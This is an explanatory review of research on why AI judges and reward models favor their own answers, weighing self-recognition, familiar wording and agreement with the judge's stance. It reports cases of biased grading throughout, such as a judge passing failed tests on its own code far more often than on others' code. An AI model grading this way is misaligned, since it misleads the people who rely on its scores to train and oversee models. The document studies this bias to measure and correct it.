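# Self-preference and stance agreement in AI graders

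## How AI graders work and why two preferences get confused

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can grade text as well as write it. A model used this way, called a judge or AI grader, takes a question, one or more answers and some guidance on what counts as a good answer, and returns a score or a verdict. Judges have spread quickly because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, work badly on open-ended questions. Much of what judges grade was written by other language models, and some of it by the judge itself.

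AI judges often rate their own answers above those of others. Researchers call this self-preference and still disagree about its cause. A judge may be responding to something in the text that marks it as its own, or it may favor any answer that states the view it would have stated, whoever wrote it. A model's own answers usually state that view, so an experiment that only counts how often a judge picks itself will give the same result in either case.

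### What judges and reward models do

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) represents grading as E ← P(x ⊕ C). The model P generates the evaluation E from the material under review, x, combined with a context, C, that contains the instructions. The notation gives little detail, but it shows that a judge need not be a special kind of model. The same network can write an answer under one prompt and grade it under another.

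*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual formats. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it sees one answer and gives it a number, such as a score from 1 to 10. Pairwise comparison catches small differences that separate scores can miss, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single-answer grading needs fewer judgments when there are many models, though its scores may shift more when the judge is replaced.

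In comparisons, the order of the answers can also affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges two very similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 23.8%. Careful experimenters therefore run every pair in both orders. Some also measure the probability the model gives each option, as Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) did in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. If the model puts four times as much probability on one option as on the other, they record a preference of 0.8, which lets them detect leanings too slight to change the verdict.

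A judge can score its own answers lower than other judges do and still rank them above other models' answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practicing U.S. physicians, then each model scored and ranked all eight answers with the names removed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5. Yet it ranked its own answer higher in 93.7% of the head-to-head comparisons. This can happen when a judge is strict with every model but stricter with the others than with itself.

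A judge can also grade against a reference answer. On ten math questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference. The reference was GPT-4's own solution, which it had written before seeing the answers it was grading. This is sensible for arithmetic, because GPT-4 could usually solve the problems on its own. On a policy question, the same procedure would tell the judge to reward answers that agree with its own.

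A reward model is similar to a judge. Developers collect pairs of answers, have people or a judge pick the better answer in each pair, and train a model to give any answer a single score, so that the preferred answer in a pair tends to score higher. They then train another model to write answers that score well. Some developers skip the separate reward model and take the reward directly from a judge. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one of two prominent ways to align models with AI feedback. Either way, the new model can pick up a bias in the grades.

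### Grading without an answer key

AI judges were used early on to score benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark of 80 open-ended questions and found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of cases, while the experts agreed with each other in 81%. Judges are also used in training, through the rewards just described. Some proposals for overseeing AI systems whose work people cannot easily check use judges too. In the debate method, for example, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a third decides which one won.

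Advice is especially hard to grade because often no answer key exists. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) had models grade whole tax strategies that other models had written. Their grades correlated with a tax expert's at between 0.30 and 0.48, compared with 0.89 when the task was to grade a single step. In public policy, *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3 write recommendations for care services and then grade them, so each model graded its own work along with that of the others. Those graders had a human-written recommendation to compare against. A grader of ordinary policy advice has no such reference, so nothing in the setup will contradict it if it is biased.

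### What the words mean

Self-preference means that a judge rates its own output above equally good output from others, whatever the cause. Panickssery and colleagues use "self" only to mean that the same underlying model did the writing and the grading, and they point out that a model can prefer its own text without recognizing it. Many researchers also use "self-preference" more loosely, for any choice of the judge's own answer. Such a choice is harmful self-preference when the judge's answer is wrong or worse than the other answer, and legitimate self-preference when it is right or better. Training should not aim to remove legitimate self-preference.

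Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from text written by others. Experimenters usually measure it by asking the model which of two texts it wrote.

Familiarity is how predictable a text is to the judge. It is usually measured by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gives to each successive token (a word or part of a word). A perplexity of 10 means that the model was about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means more familiar text. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that models tend to assign lower perplexity to their own output. But a conventional text by somebody else can be just as predictable, so familiarity does not require the judge to have written the text, let alone to recognize it as its own.

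Stance agreement means that a judge favors an answer because it states a position the judge holds, regardless of who wrote the answer. Here, saying that a model "holds" or "believes" a position means only that it gives that position when asked directly.

In a blind evaluation, the judge is not told who wrote the answers. A proxy answer is another model's answer, matched to the judge's own in correctness and used in its place as a control. Blinding alone does little to stop judges from favoring their own answers. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, blinded judges placed their own answers an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed the same answers. Revealing the names shrank the gap by about 0.09. The judges therefore did not need to see a name to favor their own answers, although they could still have been responding to style, wording or content.

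### Two policy memos

Suppose a city is deciding whether to charge drivers to enter the center at busy hours. One model writes a memo in favor of the charge, which it also recommends when asked directly. Another company's model writes a memo against it. The city removes the names and asks the first model to judge the two memos, and the first model picks its own.

The judge may have recognized its own writing, or the phrasing may have been the kind it finds predictable. It may have preferred the memo for backing the charge, in which case it would have picked a stranger's memo on the same side. Or its memo was better. The verdict fits all of these, because the winning memo differs from the losing one in author, wording, position and perhaps quality, all at once. To pull author and position apart takes four memos:

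| | Position the judge agrees with (for the charge) | Position the judge opposes (against the charge) |
|---|---|---|
| **Written by the judge** | Own memo, agreed position | Own memo, opposed position |
| **Written by another model** | Other's memo, agreed position | Other's memo, opposed position |

Ordinary grading fills the table unevenly. Other models write on both sides of the question, but a model that favors the charge seldom argues against it unless told to, so the top right cell stays nearly empty. As a result, the judge agrees with almost everything it wrote. An experimenter who fills all four cells can estimate the effects of authorship and position separately.

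The missing memo has to be written on instruction, and a model told to argue against its usual view may concede much of the opposing case. Radharapu and colleagues had models write short arguments for both sides of divisive questions, and used a second copy of the model as a critic to stop either side from conceding. Wording is harder to hold constant. A sentence that recommends the opposite of what the model would normally recommend is probably less predictable to it, even if the model wrote that sentence under instruction. Familiarity therefore tends to vary with position as well as authorship, so a four-memo experiment has to measure it separately.

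The same researchers also show how easily the two preferences get confused. They used different models as debaters and found that the share of debates a judge declared tied stayed fairly stable. They concluded that judges keep their initial stance, and called this compatible with earlier findings that models prefer their own outputs. But a judge that keeps its stance when the debaters change is responding to the position, which if anything is evidence against authorship as the cause. A steady share of ties is also weak evidence that judges keep their stance, because it doesn't show which side won the other debates.

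Researchers who grade political answers have begun to treat self-preference and stance agreement as separate problems. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests for bias about international conflicts, used Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge and left out all other Anthropic models so that the judge never graded its own family. This doesn't address the judge's own leanings toward particular countries, so a second judge from a different developer rescored every pair. *PoliticsBench* (2026) assumes that any judge has a political lean and averages the scores of three judges with different leans. One of the three, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was also among the models tested, so the self-preference problem remained, as the paper acknowledges.

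### Why a win rate cannot show a bias

Zheng and colleagues published one of the early reports of self-preference in 2023. They compared how often each of six models won under AI judges with how often it won under human judges. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. These models are obsolete, but people still cite the figures as proof of bias, which is more than Zheng and colleagues claimed. They noted that the judges also favored some other models, that they had little data, and that their study could not determine whether a bias existed. They added that a controlled test was difficult because it was hard to rewrite one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality.

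A raw win rate mixes the quality of the answers with the behavior of the judge. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model that beats a much weaker rival every time may be correct to choose itself every time. Comparing the judge's win rate with the human one, as Zheng and colleagues did, helps, but it doesn't explain why the judge and the humans differ. For example, a judge that rates long answers higher than people do will seem to favor itself if it writes long answers.

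In the medical study, the rank a judge gave its own answers reflected both their quality and the judge's favoritism. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competition, but the panel as a whole also ranked Opus 5 first, by a wide margin. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of the competition, but its answers were the weakest of the eight, and it still placed them about a third of a position higher than the other judges did. To separate favoritism from quality, Ansari and colleagues took the average rank that the seven outside judges gave an answer and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. By that measure, all eight judges favored their own answers, Opus 5 by 0.97 positions. That is close to the most it could have gained, since the outside judges already placed its answers second on average.

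Subtracting the other models' ranks controls for answer quality, as far as those models can judge it (the physicians' review was still incomplete), but does not identify the cause of the self-preference. Ansari and colleagues suggest style, formatting or habits of reasoning. A judge that favors answers recommending the treatment it would have recommended would produce the same number.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, still describe the sources of self-preference as contested. There are four candidate explanations. Panickssery and colleagues propose that a judge favors its own text because it recognizes it. Wataoka and colleagues attribute the preference to familiar wording, which a judge would favor from any author. Another possibility is that judges favor answers they already believe. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026),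 in *Judging Against the Reference*, found judges rejecting answers that matched the official reference but contradicted the judges' own knowledge. Roytburg and colleagues argue that most of the measured preference is an artifact of judges choosing unreliably on questions they themselves answered badly.

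## The view that judges favor text they recognize as their own

Panickssery and colleagues made the fullest case for this view in 2024. They hypothesized that getting better at recognizing its own text causes a model to favor that text more strongly when it acts as a judge. They measured recognition and preference in ordinary models, then trained models to recognize their own text and checked whether the preference grew as well.

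### The summarization experiment

The researchers worked with news summaries, which developers already grade with models. They took 1,000 articles, each with a human-written summary, from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. An XSUM summary is a single sentence, and a CNN/DailyMail summary is a few lines of highlights. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 wrote summaries in the same formats, and the researchers matched their punctuation and capitalization to those of the human summaries.

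The same three models then acted as judges. In the pairwise test, a judge saw the article and two summaries, one it had written and one by a person or another model. One prompt asked which summary it had written, and another asked which it preferred. In the individual test, the judge saw one summary at a time. It either answered yes or no when asked if it had written the summary, or rated the summary from 1 to 5. The researchers turned these separate answers into shares. If a judge rates its own summary 4 and another model's 3, its self-preference score for the pair is 4/(4+3), or about 0.57. On every test, a score of 0.5 means the judge leans toward neither summary.

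GPT-4 told its own summaries from the others with 73.5% accuracy, while the two weaker models were close to guessing. Llama 2 reversed its pairwise choice 89% of the time when the order of the summaries changed, so its answers mostly reflected position. When the models saw one summary at a time, only GPT-4 showed any real ability to tell authors apart, and even GPT-4 nearly always answered that it had not written the summary. Its average confidence that a summary was its own was below 0.2 for every source, including itself. Its ability showed up only in small differences between these averages, which yes-or-no answers alone would not have revealed.

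GPT-4 also had the strongest self-preference. To test whether the quality of its summaries justified this, the researchers had 20 annotators make 900 comparisons between the models' summaries. The annotators preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, a smaller advantage than GPT-4 gave itself. But they did not compare GPT-4's summaries with the human-written ones, and all three judges showed the strongest self-preference in comparisons with human-written summaries. Roytburg and colleagues have since re-tested the summarization result against a stricter control.

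### Training a judge to recognize itself

With three models, a match between recognition and preference could easily be a coincidence. Panickssery and colleagues therefore trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries and tested whether their preferences changed too. For 500 articles from one collection, they paired the model's own summary with summaries from the other sources and trained the model to identify its own by answering "1" or "2". Some runs used only 2 or 10 examples, and none of the training examples asked which summary was better. They then asked the trained models both the authorship question and the preference question about the 500 articles they had held back and about the other collection.

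These are some of the pairwise scores that Panickssery and colleagues report:

| Judge | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | Preference, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, untrained | 0.672 | 0.705 | 0.747 | 0.912 |
| GPT-3.5, untrained | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Llama 2, untrained | 0.514 | 0.511 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| GPT-3.5, trained on authorship (XSUM) | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
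| GPT-3.5, trained on authorship (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| GPT-3.5, trained on length (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |

Preference rose roughly linearly with recognition across all the runs, and the effects of training on one collection carried over to the other. Recognition and preference were also correlated at the level of individual pairs. Before training, the rank correlation between GPT-3.5's confidence that it had written an XSUM summary and its preference for that summary was 0.41. After training on 500 XSUM articles, it was 0.74.

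Llama 2 provides weaker evidence, so the case depends mainly on GPT-3.5. Llama 2's correlation on XSUM fell from 0.73 to 0.58 after the same training, and none of the versions trained on authorship scored above 0.80 for recognition. A Llama 2 trained only to answer "1" scored 0.949 on CNN/DailyMail, which looks like an error because a model that always gives the same answer must average 0.5 over the two orders.

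Fine-tuning can change a model in unintended ways, so the researchers also trained models on tasks unrelated to authorship. Some learned to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. Others learned to answer "1" every time, or at random. If fine-tuning alone inflated self-preference, these models should have preferred their own summaries more than their recognition scores would predict. Instead, they showed the same relationship between recognition and self-preference as the other models. GPT-3.5 trained on length scored far below chance on CNN/DailyMail, and its recognition and self-preference scores fell together.

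Panickssery and colleagues count this as evidence for their hypothesis, but the length result also suggests another explanation. A model trained to pick the longer of two summaries may keep doing so whatever the prompt. The authorship and preference prompts are similar and use the same one-digit answer format. If training taught GPT-3.5 to treat them as the same question, the two scores would agree regardless of how the model normally judges quality. The same could be true of the models trained on authorship, which scored 0.896 and 0.898.

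The individual test is a partial check, because a rating from 1 to 5 is a different kind of answer. The first version of Panickssery and colleagues' paper reports all of those scores, and they are mixed. After training on XSUM, GPT-3.5's preference for its own XSUM summaries over human ones rose from 0.528 to 0.753, and its recognition score rose from 0.581 to 0.778. After training on CNN/DailyMail, its ability to tell its highlights from GPT-4's rose from 0.493 to 0.721, but its preference for its own highlights over GPT-4's barely changed, from 0.492 to 0.494.

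The researchers also considered whether the causation could run the other way. A model might claim a summary as its own because the summary is good, in which case better writing would raise both the recognition and preference scores without any favoritism. They asked judges to compare summaries by the fine-tuned models with summaries by the originals. Some fine-tuned models had broken down and wrote only the characters "1" and "2". For the rest, the average preference for the fine-tuned models' summaries was 0.46, so the training had not made the models better writers.

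An ordinary judge may still be guessing authorship from quality. Panickssery and colleagues argue that a cue a model uses to recognize its own text is not a rival explanation to self-recognition. If a model identifies its own text by its wordiness, then wordiness is how recognition works. That seems right for wordiness but works less well for quality. A judge that claims whichever text it rates higher as its own has not recognized anything, and its "recognition" will match its preference automatically.

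### Swapping the labels

In a further test, the researchers used unmodified models and labeled each summary with its source, sometimes correctly and sometimes with the labels swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summary was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped ones, so swapping the labels made it favor the other summary, which was labeled as GPT-4's. GPT-3.5's preference fell from 0.61 to 0.46. The labels mattered much less on CNN/DailyMail, where GPT-4's preference fell from 0.94 to 0.89 and it still chose its own summary. The labels did not affect Llama 2's preference in either collection.

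So telling a judge who wrote a text can change its preference, at least for these models and one-sentence summaries. This supports one step in the causal chain, from a belief about authorship to a verdict. It doesn't support the other step, in which the judge works out the author from the text alone, because the label already identifies the author. GPT-4 may also have favored the name on the label because it was famous, rather than because it was its own. The effect may not hold for current models, since Ansari and colleagues' judges favored their own answers slightly less when they could see the names.

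### What two summaries of one article cannot show

If a newspaper reports that the city council approved a charge on drivers, two competent summaries will both say so, and neither will argue for or against the charge. A judge might prefer one summary because it stresses what the judge considers important, but neither gives the judge much to agree or disagree with. In terms of the four memos, the experiment varies the author but doesn't include a position.

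GPT-4's preference for its own summaries can hardly come from stance agreement, because the summaries don't take sides. This helps the self-recognition view in one respect, but it also means the experiment can't measure how much authorship matters when an answer does take a side. A judge could have a modest preference for its own summaries and a far larger one for policy memos it agrees with, and Panickssery and colleagues' results would not show the larger preference.

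Even where position is out of the picture, a preference for one's own text does not always appear. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed data from Laurito and colleagues, who had five models choose between human and model-written descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. All five models had also written descriptions, so he could fit

y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i = j] + e_ij

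In this equation, y_ij is how often model j chose model i's text over the human text, a_i is the tendency of all models to choose i's text, and b_j is j's tendency to choose model-written text in general. The term γ is any additional tendency of a model to choose its own text. Over 21,828 choices, γ was estimated at 0.019, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.046. The models shared a preference for model-written text, and any extra preference for their own was too small to detect.

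That bears on the summaries too, because the judges' self-preference was strongest against human writers, and a general preference for model prose would produce the same result in that comparison. Żatuchin ran the same analysis on a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, in which models answered questions using one retrieved passage and one that a model had written, and found a γ of 0.148. A passage that a model writes from memory also matches the model's own answer, so that study can't separate a preference for the model's own text from a preference for text it agrees with. The two datasets differ in other ways, and the second covers only four models, so this only hints that agreement produced the larger γ.

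### Whether models recognize their own text at all

The hypothesis assumes that models can recognize their own text, but two studies with larger panels found little sign that they can. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, using a method based on bank security questions. Each model was asked to write questions whose answers would let it identify another copy of itself. All ten models answered the questions without being told their purpose. Each model was then shown a question with two, three or five answers and had to pick its own. The researchers removed answers that named a model or company, varied the order of the answers and collected more than 45,000 verdicts per model.

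To compare tests with different numbers of answers, they assumed that a model gives each answer a noisy score, that its own answer scores X higher on average, and that it picks the answer with the highest score. With two answers, it picks its own with probability Φ(X/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. X = 0 gives 50%, and a negative X means the model tends to pick somebody else's answer.

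Davidson and colleagues showed models two answers and asked which one they had written. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's about 30% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so GPT-3.5 could evidently tell the answers apart, but it usually claimed the wrong one. Across the panel, weaker models claimed the answers of stronger models, and stronger models claimed their own. The pattern stayed much the same when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred. They concluded that the models were looking for the best answer and calling it theirs.

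Opus and Llama 3 70B were exceptions. On answers of up to 100 words, Opus picked its own 82% of the time when the answer opened with a preamble, such as a remark on the request, and 62% of the time when it had neither a preamble nor a refusal. For Llama 3 70B, which often compliments the user, the corresponding figures were 80% and 67%. Some models therefore do have a recognizable style, and these two stayed above chance even without its most obvious signs. The researchers suggest that the short, uniform summaries in Panickssery and colleagues' study, or its smaller panel, may explain the different result. But uniform texts should make recognition harder, so the format alone does not easily explain GPT-4's success.

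*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, could recognize their own writing. Ten models each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, on prompts that ranged from stories to opinion essays. Each model then read the texts one at a time and said whether it had written them. Only a tenth were its own, so a model that always said no would be right 90% of the time. The models' average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. When asked to name the author from a list of ten, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about the same as guessing.

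For the long texts, 97.7% of the models' guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. In the reasoning that Bai and colleagues examined, models linked good writing to a few famous developers. GPT-5 sometimes rejected the name "gpt-5" on the grounds that no such model existed yet, and in one case it answered that it had not written a text because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea." The researchers conclude that recognition is not the main cause of self-preference and suggest that familiar style is.

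Their results are convincing evidence that these models are bad at reporting which texts they wrote, but weaker evidence that the models cannot detect their own writing. The always-no baseline favors models that rarely claim a text, and a model without information about its own name cannot pick it from a list. GPT-4 also denied writing nearly every text in the summarization study, yet its confidence was informative once the researchers compared it across texts. Bai and colleagues argue that a model has to recognize its own text before it can prefer it, but a judge can respond to a feature of its writing that it cannot report. If such unreported responses count as self-recognition, though, the self-recognition hypothesis becomes hard to distinguish from the view that judges favor familiar wording.

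St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, attribute much of the disagreement to how researchers pose the question. They tested up to 21 models on four kinds of text. Models did better with two texts side by side than with one, and better when the texts appeared in the user's message than when they appeared as the model's own earlier replies. In every format, quality strongly influenced the models' guesses, and they identified stronger models' text as their own and weaker models' text as someone else's. In pairwise tests, how often a model recognized its own text explained between 61% and 89% of the variation in how often it preferred that text. Quality did not fully account for recognition, however. When the researchers estimated how each model would do against a rival with the same rating from human voters, 21 of 23 model set-ups scored above chance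 in the most favorable format.

It is unclear how a model would recognize its own text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that models can compare a text with traces of what they had intended to write. That might work within a single conversation, but a judge normally reads an answer in a new conversation, where it has no earlier intention to compare with the text.

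St. Amand and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning experiment on newer models, and made it a better test by training models to claim another model's text as their own. They first trained GPT-OSS 20B, a small OpenAI model, to recognize its own text and had it rank answers on AlpacaEval, a standard set of 805 instructions. In the most effective version of the training, its own answers rose by an average of 0.76 places. Then they trained it to claim the text of Qwen 3.0 30B, and Qwen's answers rose by 1.14 places. When they trained Qwen to claim the text of a larger GPT-OSS model, that model's answers rose by 0.33 places. Llama 3.1 8B did not fit the pattern, since training it to recognize its own text lowered the rank of its answers in five of seven versions.

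Better style recognition alone would not explain why the judges' preference moved to the model whose text they had learned to claim as their own. This shift is the best evidence so far that authorship claims and preference are connected. However, a judge rewarded for picking Qwen's text may keep picking it when asked about quality, without any notion of authorship. Training a judge to pick out Qwen's text under a neutral name, such as "type B", would help distinguish between these explanations.

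### Recognition when grading against a checklist

Most of these tests measure judges' preferences, so it is hard to separate favoritism from sound judgment. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) looked for cases in which the judge is plainly wrong. Their judges decided whether an answer met each item on a checklist. A computer can check every item for IFEval, a test of following instructions such as "no commas", and for LiveCodeBench, a programming test, so the correct verdict is known.

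Their measure starts from the items that an answer really fails. Let O(J, G) be the share of those items that judge J wrongly marks as passed when model G wrote the answer. The ratio is then

O(J, J) / average of O(J, G) over unrelated models G

A value of 1 means that the judge is as lenient with its own failures as with those of other models, and 2 means that it passes its own twice as often. The average for other models excludes those from the judge's own family. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, about 20. On LiveCodeBench it passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own code had failed, or 38%, compared with an average of 1.9% of the tests that unrelated models' code had failed. Most judges were much closer to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.78 and Qwen 3 235B scored 0.83, and on IFEval no judge scored above 1.5.

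A strong programmer's mistakes may be harder to spot, which would raise the ratio even without favoritism. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on only the tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still about five times as likely to pass its own code. This comparison controls for test difficulty, but not fully for how subtle the bug is.

They then asked nine judges with publicly available weights whether they had written each answer, and split the judges' own answers accordingly:

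| Benchmark | Ratio when the judge recognized its answer | Ratio when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| IFEval | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench | 1.01 | 0.78 |

On LiveCodeBench, the judges were almost twice as lenient with code they recognized as their own as with code from unrelated models, and they were stricter with their own code when they failed to recognize it, as the self-recognition view predicts. The gap on IFEval is small and could be due to chance. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, has no answers a computer can check, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges as the standard. On HealthBench, the judges were less lenient with their own answers when they did not recognize them, but showed almost no self-preference when they did.

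However, the researchers did not control which code the judges recognized, and a judge that guesses authorship from quality would give the same result. If such a judge misses a bug in its own code, it will mark the tests as passed and also label the code as its own. If it detects the bug, it will do neither. Recognized code then gets more lenient grades than unrecognized code, even though the judge cannot tell who wrote either. Researchers could check this by looking at how the judge grades other models' code that it wrongly labels as its own. If it is just as lenient there, the leniency comes from its assessment of the code, or perhaps from the mistaken attribution, rather than from having written the code.

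Pombal and colleagues also examined length and familiarity. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own answers and 5.32 for the longest, perhaps because long programs are harder to check. The ratio rose slightly on HealthBench, from 0.96 to 1.10, and showed no steady trend on IFEval. To test familiarity, they sorted all answers by perplexity and compared the judges' own answers with others in the same quarter. If judges only favored predictable text, the ratio should have dropped to 1. Among the most predictable answers, it was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, but 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. The less predictable quarters contained too few of the judges' own answers to support much of a conclusion. Familiar wording therefore does not seem to explain all of the leniency toward code, but each quarter is a broad group, and a judge's own code could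 still have been the most predictable within it.

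## The view that judges favor familiar wording, whoever wrote it

Wataoka and colleagues proposed in 2024 that self-preference is a special case of a general preference for predictable text. If so, a judge should be equally likely to pick its own answer or one from another source when the two are equally good and equally predictable to the judge.

### How perplexity works

For an answer made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, written in reply to a prompt x, the perplexity is

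PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

where p is the probability the judge gives each token after reading the prompt and everything before that token. This equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities.

The memo in favor of the traffic charge might contain the phrase "the charge reduces congestion". If each word is one token and the judge assigns the four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.625 and 0.8, their product is 0.0625. The fourth root of that is 0.5, so the perplexity is 2. If another writer ends the phrase with "gridlock" instead, and the judge assigns that word a probability of only 0.05, the product falls to about 0.0039 and the perplexity rises to 4.

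The two phrases mean the same thing, but one unexpected word doubles the perplexity. "The charge increases congestion" could also have a perplexity of 4 if the judge rarely makes that claim. Perplexity rises with both unexpected wording and unexpected content, so a finding that judges favor low-perplexity text is compatible with judges favoring claims they agree with.

### Eight judges compared with human voters

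Wataoka and colleagues used a dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. It contains 33,000 conversations. Eight of the models that had written the answers then judged the pairs, in both orders. The researchers measured bias as

Bias = P(Y′ = 1 | S = 1, Y = 1) − P(Y′ = 1 | S = 0, Y = 1)

Y is the answer the voter preferred, Y′ is the answer the judge preferred, and S is the answer the judge wrote. The first term is how often the judge agrees with voters who preferred its own answer, and the second is how often it agrees with voters who preferred the other one. GPT-4 agreed with 1,852 of the 1,960 votes for its own answers (94.5%) but 118 of the 278 votes against them (42.4%), so its bias was 0.520.

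They also calculated a simpler measure that leaves out the votes, P(Y′ = 1 | S = 1) − P(Y′ = 1 | S = 0). It shows how strongly a judge favors its own answers, whether or not they are better.

| Judge | Lean toward own answers, ignoring votes | Bias relative to voters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.749 | 0.520, the highest |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.382 | Clearly positive |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.191 | Near zero |
| Koala 13B | 0.175 | Clearly positive |
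| Vicuna 7B | 0.052 | Near zero |
| OASST-Pythia 12B | 0.006 | Negative |
| StableLM 7B | −0.032 | Negative |
| Dolly 12B | −0.069 | Negative |

GPT-4's score probably overstates its bias, because voters preferred its answers 88% of the time and voters make mistakes. Suppose a model's answers are better in 900 of 1,000 pairs, and voters pick the worse answer 10% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with 98.8% of the votes for that model but only 50% of the votes against it, since half of those votes would be errors. This unbiased judge would still get a bias score of 0.49, the difference between the two rates.

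Some of GPT-4's disagreements with voters look like matters of taste. When a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-3.5 just gave a list, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings and then gave one. The voter and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may favor answers that follow its own policies on how to respond. That is closer to agreement than to familiar wording, although the agreement is about how to answer rather than what is true.

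### Comparing own and other text at the same perplexity

To test the familiarity account, the researchers grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. In each group, they compared how often the judge and the voters picked the first answer. Five of the six judges tended to pick the more predictable answer, and four of them (both Vicunas, Koala and OASST-Pythia) did so more strongly than the voters. Perplexity also affected the choices of several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models more than it affected the voters' choices.

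They then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. At a given difference in perplexity, the same four judges picked their own answers about as often as they picked other models' answers, as the familiarity account predicts.

However, the test left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. Of the four judges that fit the prediction, only Vicuna 13B and Koala 13B had shown a clear self-preference. So the test explains the self-preference of two small models from 2023, but leaves open whether it also explains GPT-4's. The result is also a correlation. Predictable answers differ from unpredictable ones in many ways, and the researchers did not change an answer's wording to see if the verdict changed.

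### Rewriting both answers in one style

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, did change the wording. They first needed a measure of self-preference that allows for quality, and defined the DBG score, the difference between a biased judge and a "gold" judge:

DBG = E[σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

Here δ is how much better the judge's answer is than its rival's, b is the extra credit the judge gives its own answer, and σ is the logistic function, which converts a difference in scores into a probability of winning. E is the average over all questions. In practice, they took the win rate a judge gave its own answers and subtracted the win rate those answers got from a panel of three other models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3).

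The subtraction can reverse a conclusion. Qwen 2.5 72B picked its own answers over those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time, slightly less often than the panel did (54.5%). Without the panel's figure, 52.3% would look like a slight self-preference. Small models had much higher scores than large ones. The 0.5B version of Qwen 2.5 scored 41.7 points, and the 14B version scored 2.1.

The panel only roughly approximates the truth, agreeing with human annotators 74% of the time on 100 questions. With 500 questions per test, sampling error alone is about two points, so a score of 1 or 2 is hard to distinguish from zero.

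For the style experiment, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style, either "attractive" or humorous, and removed that model from the panel. When Llama 3.1 8B and 70B judged each other's answers, the smaller model's score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points after the attractive rewrite, and the larger model's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. In a similar test with the humorous style, Qwen 2.5 7B's score fell from 8.4 to 5.9. The formula is unlikely to have caused these drops. A bias of b = 0.5 adds about 12 points when two answers are equally good, but only 4 when the judge's own answer is much better (δ = 2). Rewriting probably brings the answers closer in quality, which would raise the score if the bias stayed the same.

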